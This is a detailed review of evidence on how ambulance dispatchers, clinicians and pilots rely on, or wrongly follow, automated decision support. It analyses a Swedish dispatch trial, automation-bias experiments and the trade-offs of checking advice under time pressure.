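Spangler and colleagues had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Stopping for a deadline is much less worrying than stopping because the results look good. They had also written the main analysis code on simulated data before extracting any outcomes. But the trial was small for the effect it was designed to detect. Pilot data had suggested a rise from 65.3% to 70.3%, and the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives about 1,370 situations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 1,245 in total, the chance was a little under half. Trials of this size that reach significance tend to overstate the effect, although the 5.8-point result is close to the 5 points expected from the pilot data.

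The p-value of 0.047 is also sensitive to the random values used to fill gaps in the data. Ambulance records lacked 11–14% of the values for each vital sign, and hospital records reduced the gaps to 4–5%. Spangler and colleagues filled the remaining gaps ten times with plausible, partly random values and pooled the results. They report that a different random seed can move the p-value to either side of the significance threshold, and they ask readers not to treat 0.047 as a pass.

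The researchers expected some dispatchers to press the button again if the first press put them in the control group, so the software kept the same set of patients in the same group. Dispatchers could still get around this by adding another patient to the comparison. In 350 of the 1,845 randomisations (19%), no ambulance left before the next comparison that included the same patients, and the researchers excluded these cases. Of the 350, 200 were in the control group, more than would be likely by chance. The final groups were also uneven, with 660 situations in the tool group and 585 in the control group.

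The researchers also dropped 250 situations because a patient, informed by letter afterwards, declined to take part. In all, a third of the randomised situations are missing from the main analysis. The remaining patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex, and Spangler and colleagues think bias is unlikely. But randomisation guarantees a fair comparison only if the losses are unrelated to the group, and the repeated presses were apparently related to it.

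Dispatchers who press again after getting no advice presumably want it, so a general dislike of the tool is probably not why they overrode it in other cases.

### What the overrides cost

Dispatchers who saw the mark sent the ambulance to the marked patient in 80.9% of situations. The tool's influence was smaller than the trial's compliance figure alone suggests, because dispatchers in the control group, who did not see the mark, chose the same patient as the tool in 54.0% of situations.

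Together, the two figures suggest that in roughly 54 of 100 situations the dispatcher would have chosen the tool's patient anyway. In the other 46, the mark changed the dispatcher's decision about 27 times, and the dispatcher overrode it the remaining 19 times. So when the dispatcher would have chosen someone else, the mark changed the decision nearly 60% of the time. This assumes that the two groups faced similar situations and that the mark never led a dispatcher to reject a marked patient they would otherwise have chosen.

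To see whether the overrides helped, Spangler and colleagues estimated how often the ambulance would have gone to the sickest patient if dispatchers had followed every recommendation. The answer was 72.2%, which is 3.9 points higher than the 68.3% they achieved. All of that difference must come from the 19.1% of situations with an override, since in the rest the dispatcher and the tool made the same choice. Therefore:

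points lost = share overridden × (tool's accuracy − dispatcher's accuracy in those cases)

3.9 = 0.191 × difference, so the difference ≈ 20 points

In the roughly 126 cases where dispatchers overrode the tool, its choice was right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. If each case had involved two patients with different scores, the tool would have been right in about 76 and the dispatcher in about 50. Many overrides were therefore justified, but more were under-reliance, and the net loss was about 26 correct choices.

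Accuracy rose by 5.8 points and the mark changed about 27% of decisions, so in the cases where it changed the decision, the tool's choice was right about 22 points more often than the choice it replaced. This is nearly the same as the tool's advantage in the cases where dispatchers overrode it. If dispatchers had been good at spotting the tool's mistakes, its advantage would have been much smaller in the cases they overrode than in the cases they accepted. These numbers suggest that whether dispatchers accepted the advice was only weakly related to whether it was right.

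Both figures are rough. With only 126 overrides, sampling error alone means the first could be anywhere from about 4 to 37 points, and the second rests on a difference between groups that barely reached statistical significance. The researchers also came up with the full-compliance estimate after planning the trial. It treats each patient's NEWS as fixed, although the patient who waited had vital signs taken later and may have got better or worse by then. Ties count as correct for both the dispatcher and the tool, which makes them look more alike than they were.

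Judging by NEWS may count some reasonable overrides as errors. An old woman with a broken hip can be in great pain but have nearly normal vital signs. A dispatcher who sends her the ambulance ahead of a man with a fever and a fast pulse has made an error by the trial's measure, though many people would make the same choice. Compared with dispatchers, the model tended to favour patients with breathing difficulty, patients with fever or infection, and those in a category for general complaints in the elderly. NEWS includes breathing and temperature, so some of the model's advantage may come from favouring patients with the signs that NEWS measures. The result on the four outcomes is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the model had trained on those outcomes.

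Spangler and colleagues conclude that the field needs to learn how to build trust in such tools, and they cite the Copenhagen trial as a second case. In their own trial, more trust would have helped if it had led dispatchers to follow the tool more often in all kinds of situations. But even if dispatchers had always followed it, the ambulance would have gone to the wrong patient in almost 28% of situations. A dispatcher who could recognise some of those would do better than either the tool alone or the current mix of following and overriding it.

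### The red and orange marks

The confidence mark was supposed to help with that. The researchers set the cut-off between red and orange so that each colour would appear in about half the situations in the pilot data. The marked patient was the sickest in 78.5% of situations with a red mark and 67.4% of those with an orange one. But dispatchers followed the red mark in 81.7% of situations and the orange mark in 80.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

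The dispatchers therefore overrode the tool about as often when it was reliable as when it was not. By another post hoc estimate, if they had obeyed every red mark and otherwise decided as they did, they would have chosen the sickest patient in 71.8% of situations, almost as many as with full compliance. Overrides lowered the rate of choosing the sickest patient by 3.9 percentage points, of which 3.5 came from situations with a red mark.

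The published percentages imply that about 43% of the marks were red, which gives roughly 52 overrides of a red mark and 74 of an orange one. By the previous section's calculation, the tool's choice was right about 44 percentage points more often than the dispatchers' when they overrode a red mark, but only about 4 points more often when they overrode an orange one. Their judgement in those orange cases was therefore roughly as good as the tool's. The numbers are small and the estimates could change considerably, but the difference between the colours is large. A centre could ask staff to give a reason for overriding red marks but not orange ones, which would target the overrides that seem to have reduced accuracy the most.

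The reason dispatchers ignored the colours is unknown. They may have thought the colours described the patient. In emergency work, red usually means urgent and orange slightly less urgent, and neither colour suggests that a computer's output is uncertain.

### Almost four years of use

A trial this long can show whether people's use of a tool changes as they get used to it. Spangler and colleagues expected that compliance might rise as users got used to the tool or fall if it disappointed them, but found no clear evidence of either. The odds of compliance changed by a factor of 0.98 a month (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.001, p = 0.07), which is weak evidence for either a decline or stability. At that rate, compliance would fall from, say, 87% to about 73% over the whole trial.

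The researchers also looked for spillover, in which dispatchers learn from the tool and then do better without it, as may have happened in Copenhagen. The control group's accuracy stayed flat, with a monthly factor of 1.00. Either the dispatchers didn't learn anything from the tool's marks that helped them work without it, or they learned in the first weeks, before a trend could show.

The third concern was drift, a loss of accuracy as patients or the way nurses write notes become less like the data the model was trained on. A monitoring committee tracked the correlation between the risk scores and NEWS without looking at which group each situation belonged to. It saw a possible decline early on, and the researchers retrained the model on newer data in December 2021. They retrained it again in June 2024, when Västmanland joined. The correlation held steady after each update, but this is less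 reassuring for a centre that plans to install a model without monitoring or retraining it. Retraining is also complicated by missing data, because crews can't record outcomes for patients who never got an ambulance.

The model's discrimination was modest, with a C-index between 0.583 and 0.746 depending on the outcome. The C-index is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Spangler and colleagues suggest adding the audio of the call and the patient's medical records to the model's inputs. Once the risk score was known, age and sex did not help to predict NEWS, but two of the 41 call types, fever and breathing difficulty, still did.

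### Which vehicle to send when the event is complex

Software that recommends a vehicle has to handle the situations the Swedish dispatchers had already removed, those in which logistics should decide. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), a study from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, analysed how ambulance dispatchers used a system that automatically assigns vehicles to medical emergencies. Dispatchers relied on the system less as events became more complex, even though the main argument for such systems is that they help people with decisions too complicated to work out in a hurry.

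The study links this pattern to trust and to how transparent the system is, but it could equally reflect good judgement. In a crash with several injured people and a blocked road, some facts may be reported only over the radio, and dispatchers should use a system less when it lacks those facts. Measuring how often they use it doesn't show which explanation is right. A researcher would have to compare dispatchers' manual choices with the system's choices in simple and complex events, as the Swedish full-compliance estimate does for red and orange marks.

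Dispatchers' own accounts make it plausible that some of the missing facts are real. In interviews for *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, dispatchers described a trade-off over coverage. Sending a distant ambulance may get help to one patient sooner than waiting for a nearer one, but it may also leave a whole area without a vehicle. They welcomed automation that made them faster, but wanted safeguards for calls that depend on listening to the context, such as complex psychiatric emergencies or suspicions that someone at the address is at risk of abuse.

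*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) describes how staff decide where to send specialist critical care teams. On paper they answer two separate questions, whether the patient could benefit from a team and whether the service can get one there. In practice they answer both together, because whether to send the last free team depends on who might need it next and whether another team is about to finish early. A tool that ranks patients by medical risk addresses only the first question. If staff override it because of the second, compliance will fall even though nobody doubts the ranking.

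### How much other evidence there is

The review by Lee and colleagues covers 18 studies published since January 2021 and concludes that the two randomised trials showed "no consistent improvement" across dispatch outcomes. That is fair, but the trials tested different advice on different decisions, so a null result in one does not contradict a small gain in the other. Lee and colleagues rated the Swedish trial at high risk of bias, plausibly because of its repeated randomisations and many exclusions after randomisation. A single reviewer made the risk-of-bias ratings, and the team added them only after peer reviewers asked for them.

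Eleven of the 18 studies developed a model and tested it on past data from the same source. None tested it on independent data, such as calls from another service, and none checked calibration (whether patients given a 20% risk have the outcome about 20% of the time). Comparisons with human staff are mixed. Chin and colleagues' model was right in 75.0% of cases and dispatchers in 76.8%. Wang and colleagues' model was more accurate than call-centre specialists (60.8% against 47.6%) and overestimated urgency in fewer cases. But it underestimated urgency in slightly more (8.1% against 6.7%), which is the error that matters for a patient who is sicker than the caller makes it sound.

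In one study in the review, Shekhar and colleagues had a large language model choose between ambulance requests in written scenarios. They used GPT-4o Mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, and its choices matched those of paramedics in 76.5% of the scenarios, rising to 93.8% where the paramedics were unanimous. However, agreement with experts is a weak test for this task, because the Swedish dispatchers and nurses did little better than random choice when they worked without their decision support tool.

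## How people come to follow wrong advice

In the Swedish trial, whether dispatchers accepted the tool's choice depended little on whether it was right. Psychologists have several explanations for why people follow a machine that is wrong, some of which they tested in flight simulators long before the trial. A simpler alternative to all of these is that people who sensibly rely on a usually correct tool will follow some of its errors.

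*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes good reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. People may manage this only partly. In the experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, for example, participants followed 75.3% of an aid's correct manoeuvre recommendations and 56.6% of its incorrect ones.

### The flight-simulation experiments

In a 1992 simulator study, pilots faced an engine fire and a checklist that told them to shut down the wrong engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of pilots with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine even though the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, compared with 25% of pilots with a traditional one. These were all commission errors, but later experiments also counted omission errors.

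*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They steered with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on six occasions it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

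| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without the aid faced the same six events and missed almost none, so the aid must have caused most of the omission errors. It still improved the overall score by five points, because it was right most of the time.

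A second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Having a partner did not measurably reduce either kind of error, although the partners also had multiplication problems to solve. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not help, and neither did training that told students they must check. Students who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

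### Advice as a shortcut

One explanation is that people rely on the machine's answer because doing so takes less effort than searching and reasoning for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias.

Shortcuts can be sensible, though. A check is worth making when the chance that the advice is wrong, multiplied by the harm the check would prevent, outweighs the time and effort of checking. In Skitka's simulation, about 6% of the instructions were wrong and a check took one glance at the same screen, so the students had little excuse for skipping it, although they were risking only a score.

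*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites an earlier review which found that undue trust becomes more likely as advice gets harder to verify. That fits the idea that people follow advice as a shortcut, but a sensible user would also check less often when checking takes more effort. A better test would raise the stakes while keeping the tool's accuracy and the effort of checking the same. Sensible users would then check more often, but people who were only saving effort would not.

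### Failing to look, or looking and deferring anyway

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine's advice without checking available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they know about that evidence and follow the advice anyway.

Skitka tested whether people make commission errors because they fail to look at conflicting information or because they see it and discount it. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They chose between the two sources 18 times, each time knowing how reliable each one was. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average was 0.01, and most students chose whichever source was more reliable. This suggests that people in the earlier simulator study had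 failed to look at the gauges, since the students did not discount the gauges when they could see both sources. But some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, and these leanings cancelled out in the average.

Medical students showed a similar weakness in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and colleagues, 2017). The 120 participants prescribed drugs in a simulated system whose alerts were correct, incorrect or absent. In simple cases, correct support reduced missed prescribing errors by 38.3%, and incorrect support increased them by 33.3%. Jovchevski and colleagues note that participants made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed a false alert.

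To find out whether people checked a tool's advice, researchers have to record what they do, for instance by logging which screens they open, because asking them afterwards is unreliable. In a simulator study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that the pilots often "remembered" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A log can also show whether people who check less are being negligent or sensible. It is reasonable to make fewer checks after learning that they rarely find anything, but people should still check in situations where the tool is known to be weak.

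Critics object that strong automation bias may not exist. People who side with the machine despite contrary evidence may have little confidence in their own judgment, in which case deferring is rational. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that reliance should depend on how good the system is, not on how confident the user feels. They point to a game in which players had to predict whether a partner would cooperate. Among players who had judged a partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did so when an AI recommended it. The same recommendation from a human expert had no significant effect. The stated source of the advice therefore mattered as well as its content, although players who believed that AI predicts such behaviour better than people do would have had a reason to treat the two differently.

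### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) moved their estimates more than 50% of the way towards the software's, which the study treats as exceeding a benchmark for rational use of advice. But 50% is the right benchmark only if the person and the software are equally accurate. If neither is systematically too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight to give the advice is:

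weight = (own typical error)² ÷ [(own typical error)² + (software's typical error)²]

If a pathologist's estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points and the software's are typically off by 5, the pathologist should move 80% of the way toward the software's estimate. Moving more than halfway therefore doesn't by itself show bias.

A better test is to vary whether people see the advice before or after forming their own view, because sensible users should reach the same conclusion either way. Romeo and Conti report an experiment in which people who saw the AI's suggestion first were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Asking people to judge first also has drawbacks. In another study Romeo and Conti review, people who had already committed to an answer sometimes stuck to it, or later trusted the AI too much because it had agreed with them.

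When researchers record a person's first answer, they can also measure over-reliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which someone had the correct answer and changed it to match wrong advice. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study that meets this standard, in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance. The experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's in 67 cases, which improved the result in 29 and made it worse in 38. This suggests that they were not good at choosing when to defer to the AI.

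### Trust after a run of correct answers

People find it hard to doubt a tool that has just been right ten times in a row. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy fell steeply on those 12.

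Some of that trust was reasonable, because the researchers had shown the radiologists a misleading sample. A tool that is right 70% of the time, as this one was after the opening run, would get ten in a row right only about once in 35 attempts, so the radiologists had good grounds to think it was more accurate than that. Because all of them saw the same opening run, the experiment can't show how much difference it made.

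In a study that Romeo and Conti describe, users who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Sensible users with the same complete record should reach similar opinions, whatever order it came in. Another warning sign is trust that spreads from one tool to another. Romeo and Conti report that people tend to extend trust this way between AI systems, but not between human teammates. For example, a dispatcher's good experience with transcription software is not evidence that a risk score on the same screen is accurate.

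People can rely too much on an aid even when they don't trust it highly. Skitka's students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, but they followed most of its wrong instructions. Those who thought it failed more often made fewer errors. They may have checked it more because they distrusted it, or they may have noticed more of its failures because they checked it more.

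### Responsibility shared with the machine

People may also check less because they feel the machine is partly responsible for the result. In Skitka's first experiment, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. The students answered this questionnaire after the flights, so some may have given that answer to explain a poor performance.

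Sensible deference depends on how good the advice is and how serious a mistake would be, not on who would be blamed. Researchers can therefore hold randomly chosen users accountable for the outcome and see whether they check more. Mosier and colleagues tried this with professional pilots and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites a different flight simulation in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. In Kupfer and colleagues' own study of staff selection, as Romeo and Conti summarise it, emphasising responsibility did not significantly change how thoroughly people checked, but telling them about possible AI errors did. Reminding staff that the decision is theirs probably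 does little on its own to make them check more carefully.

### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested how much predictions of varying quality sway people in a task close to emergency work. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitor patients remotely and judge which were heading for an emergency. Most of the students were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, according to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

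Each participant reviewed ten real cases from intensive care and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. The screen always showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, participants also saw:

- no AI assistance
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

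Participants did well if they were more concerned about the emergency patients than about the others. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker.

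A loss can exceed 100% because it is measured against how well participants separated emergencies from other patients without help. If unaided nurses rate their concern at an average of 6 for emergency patients and 4 for the others, the gap is 2 points. A 100% loss would remove that gap, and a 120% loss would reverse it, so that nurses were slightly more concerned about the patients who were not in danger.

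The loss is larger than the gain, but this does not mean that people find bad predictions more persuasive than good ones. Suppose they give every prediction the same weight *w*, and that the best and worst predictions are equally extreme in opposite directions. If the predictions separate the patients *k* times as widely as unaided nurses do, then:

gain from the best predictions = *w* × (*k* − 1)

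loss from the worst predictions = *w* × (*k* + 1)

The loss exceeds the gain by 2*w*. The midpoints of the published ranges are a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, which give a *w* of 24% and a *k* of 3.5. Participants who moved about a quarter of the way towards every prediction would therefore have produced both results.

Giving predictions a constant weight of a quarter becomes a problem when the patient's data contradict them. The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own, and its misleading predictions made them misjudge those cases. Follow-on analyses suggested that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. Sensible users would have given a prediction less weight when the vital signs clearly contradicted it.

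The results do not show that such a tool is harmful on average. If every prediction were either the best or the worst kind, the gains would outweigh the losses once about 64% were the best kind. But this calculation treats every point of concern as equally important, and a missed emergency usually matters more than an unnecessary check on a stable patient.

### Whether expertise protects people

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and found broad agreement that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias. But that protection is only partial. In the mammogram study and in a study of 30 physicians reading heart tracings, wrong advice lowered accuracy in every group.

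| Readers | Accuracy without wrong advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings: other physicians | 86.4% | 27.4% |
| Heart tracings: physicians in specialist cardiology training | 84.9% | 41.7% |
| Mammograms: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Within each study, the groups perform almost the same when the advice is right and differ when it is wrong. A manager who compared staff only on days when the software worked well would not see how much experience helps.

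Experience protects people better against some errors than others. Romeo and Conti report that inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram study made more commission errors, while omission errors were similar in all groups. In Skitka's simulator, training about automation bias likewise reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In one study that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, experienced pilots were even more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the software, but warns that this could also lead them to underuse accurate advice.

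The type of expertise may matter more than years of service. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds, those with specific training in wound care and those who made better initial diagnoses were less likely to agree with false recommendations. Someone who can reach a good answer alone can compare the advice with it. Without the tool, the Swedish dispatchers ranked patients little better than random choice, so ambulance dispatchers are poorly placed to make that comparison.

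*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) examined whether military education helps. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct.

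In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages apparently include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

The cadets' training may explain the gap, but they were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Cadets also changed their answers less often overall, including when the advice came from a human. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The public survey dates from 2022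 and the cadets' from 2025, so three more years of exposure to AI may also have contributed.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that people were more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice. However, the number of rounds suggests that the analysis includes cases where the person had already given the answer that the AI then recommended. About 44% of the cadets' 2,360 rounds had AI advice and half were easy, which gives roughly 520 easy rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516. Advice was correct in about half of these, so the 229 recorded rejections would be nearly 90% of all the correct advice. This is implausible for people who usually identified the aircraft correctly themselves, unless keeping a correct answer counted as a rejection. People probably rejected correct advice much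 less often than reported.

Trained crews have made fatal mistakes both by following a system's wrong advice and by acting against its correct information. Jovchevski and colleagues recount that during the 2003 Iraq War, operators of the US Patriot missile system accepted its threat classifications and hit two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

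### From students to working dispatchers

Laboratory studies are a poor guide to how often dispatchers will follow wrong advice. Researchers need many errors, so they made the advice wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and about half of the aircraft rounds. Participants' mistakes harm no patients, and they usually first use the tool on the day of the experiment, whereas Copenhagen's dispatchers had more than a year to learn that most alerts were false. The Swedish dispatchers rejected roughly two-fifths of the recommendations that differed from their own choice.

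Doctors in live practice may also be less easily swayed by advice than experiments suggest. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical classifier could barely tell whether physicians' notes came from consultations with or without a chatbot's help, so the physicians were evidently not copying its output wholesale. But the comparison pooled all consultations, so it does not show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

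Errors can be easier to catch in a laboratory than in a dispatch centre. The students in Skitka's experiment could check the aid against gauges that were never wrong, but a dispatcher has to check it against the account of a frightened caller, who may mistake gasping for breathing. Such poor evidence makes it more reasonable to defer to the software, but it also makes the software's errors harder to notice.

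People have trouble telling good advice from bad, and this is the finding most likely to apply elsewhere. The nurses and nursing students at Ohio State did not reliably recognise misleading predictions, and the Swedish dispatchers had similar trouble with their tool. If other dispatchers have the same trouble, then the more they trusted a tool, the more of its advice they would follow, whether right or wrong.

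## What time pressure does to checking

A dispatcher who doubts advice can ask the caller another question, consult a colleague or look up the patient's history. Each check takes time, and the patient or the next caller has to wait. Checking less in a busy hour may therefore be sensible or dangerous, depending on what the check would have found and how much harm the wait would have done.

### How long a call lasts

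Norwegian regulations require dispatch centres to answer 90% of calls to the medical emergency number within 10 seconds. The target sets no limit on the length of a call, but a dispatcher who is still on one call cannot answer the next, so in practice it shortens conversations too. For *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 dispatchers in Oslo, whose centre takes more than 260,000 emergency calls a year, or about 30 an hour. All of them described a very high workload and too few staff, and they felt compelled to keep calls short.

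Most of the dispatchers thought that a patient's medical history, medication and risk factors matter when a stroke is in doubt, but they often had no time to ask about them. One said that under time pressure "the questioning becomes more symptom-based". They could also seldom consult a colleague or the doctor on call. These checks help with vague symptoms such as dizziness or confusion, which the dispatchers found hardest to judge, whereas a drooping face or a weak arm takes little time to recognise.

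In the team's earlier study at the same centre, dispatchers spent a median of 55 seconds assessing patients whose strokes they missed. Jamtli and colleagues take this as a sign that short calls lead to missed strokes, but dispatchers may also end a call sooner because it sounds harmless. Comparing these calls with equally vague ones in which dispatchers did identify the stroke would help separate the two explanations.

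The Oslo dispatchers had no AI tool, but they did have a protocol to support their decisions. Its 39 cards list symptoms and the response to each. The protocol is meant to leave room for professional judgement, but many of the dispatchers followed it strictly and sent ambulances they thought unnecessary, partly because following it protected them if someone complained. More time would not have helped in those cases, because the dispatchers had already concluded that the advice was wrong.

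### Eyes and hands in the ambulance

Ambulance crews can examine the patient, but their attention is limited. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 US paramedics and emergency medical technicians, who mentioned 18 technologies, from the radio to AI tools that search the medical literature. Sixteen need both eyes and hands. The exceptions are ordinary phone calls and the telephone line for consulting a doctor. The researchers inferred this from how the devices operate and did not observe crews using them.

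Multiple resource theory holds that two tasks interfere more when they need the same sense or the same kind of action. A paramedic can listen to the radio while watching a patient breathe, but cannot read a tablet while watching the patient. Advice on a screen therefore draws the paramedic's eyes away from the patient, whose condition may be the best evidence that the advice is wrong. Spoken advice would avoid this conflict, but it would compete with what the paramedic hears from the patient, the partner and the radio.

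Fifteen of the 25 participants worried that AI would add to their mental load or disrupt their attention. Four thought it might take too long to use, especially if they had to verify its output against another source. Participants also described tunnel vision, in which they concentrate on the most urgent treatment and miss other things.

Several said that people under stress fall back on their training rather than rise to the occasion. Hou and colleagues cite a supporting simulation by LeBlanc and colleagues, in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, recall of the case and overall performance got worse. Crews are therefore more likely to carry out a check on a stressful call if they have practised it as a fixed step than if it depends on somebody becoming suspicious.

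Crews already check what the dispatcher tells them. Nineteen of the 25 said that passing information from caller to dispatcher to ambulance was like a game of telephone, and one had arrived at calls for abdominal pain to find patients in cardiac arrest. Crews have learned to assess every patient afresh, whatever the dispatcher told them. This adds almost no work because they have to examine the patient anyway.

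### When a check is worth the delay

Written out in full, the earlier rule for sensible checking is to check first when:

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × harm avoided > harm from the delay

The second factor is easy to forget. It is zero if the caller cannot answer the question, and effectively zero if the dispatcher will follow the protocol whatever the answer.

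The following numbers are invented. They measure harm in points, with 100 points for a death. A check takes one minute in both cases. In the first case, software warns of a cardiac arrest. In the second, it puts a patient last in the queue for an ambulance.

| | Cardiac arrest alert | Low-priority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the advice is wrong | 80% | 10% |
| Chance that the check reveals it | 90% | 40% |
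| Harm avoided by catching the error | 1 point | 20 points |
| **Expected benefit of checking** | **0.72 points** | **0.80 points** |
| **Expected harm from the delay** | **1.00 point** | **0.05 points** |
| Check first? | No | Yes |

The ranking justifies a minute's check and the alert does not, even though the alert is eight times as likely to be wrong and a check is more likely to expose its error. A minute without chest compressions lowers a cardiac arrest patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points. One alert in five is real, so the expected harm from checking an alert is 1 point, whereas acting on a false one leads to an unnecessary ambulance trip and perhaps some bruises. An error in the ranking could leave a seriously ill patient waiting for another hour, and a minute's check makes little difference to people who have already waited for most of an hour.

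Checking the alert can be worthwhile if the check is shorter. If two questions take 20 seconds and reveal just as much as the longer check, the delay loses only 0.33 points. The break-even point is about 43 seconds. On these numbers, a dispatcher should ask the two questions and then act, even if some doubt remains.

Checking can also lead a dispatcher to reject a correct alert, for example when the caller mistakes gasping for breathing. If this happens in one real arrest in 20 and loses 20 points each time, it adds 0.2 points to the loss from checking (20% × 5% × 20). The 20-second check is still worthwhile, but by about half the previous margin.

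Checking also does more harm when calls are queuing. Suppose the person checking the ranking also answers the phone, four callers are waiting, and a minute's delay harms each of them by 0.2 points on average. The total harm from the delay rises from 0.05 to 0.85 points, which is more than the check prevents. The Oslo dispatchers may be right to ask fewer questions at those times. If so, adding another person to answer the phones would help, whereas telling the dispatchers to be more careful would not.

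### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Experiments can show whether time pressure only makes people check advice less or also makes them lose the ability to tell good advice from bad. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from software on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

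The study counted a case as automation bias if an expert first put the image on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for genetic testing, and then switched to the wrong side, where the software's estimate was. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown. With samples of this size, the countdown could still have raised the true rate by up to about 4 percentage points.

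Errors in the final estimates were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points in the 19 cases with the countdown and 19.4 in the 19 cases without it. The researchers did not test this difference for significance. The usual formula, applied to the published averages and spreads, gives a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points smaller to 21 points larger with the countdown, so the difference could be due to chance.

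The evidence is firmer that the experts relied more on the software under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This may have been reasonable, because their average error without the software's help was 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. If the software was as accurate as an unhurried expert, the earlier formula for weighing advice gives a best weight of 0.50 without the countdown and about 0.56 with it, which is roughly the increase the study found.

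The greater reliance did little harm on average. Under the countdown, the experts' average error with the software was 12.2 points, slightly less than when they worked without help or a time limit. But someone who gives all advice more weight will also make larger errors when the advice is bad.

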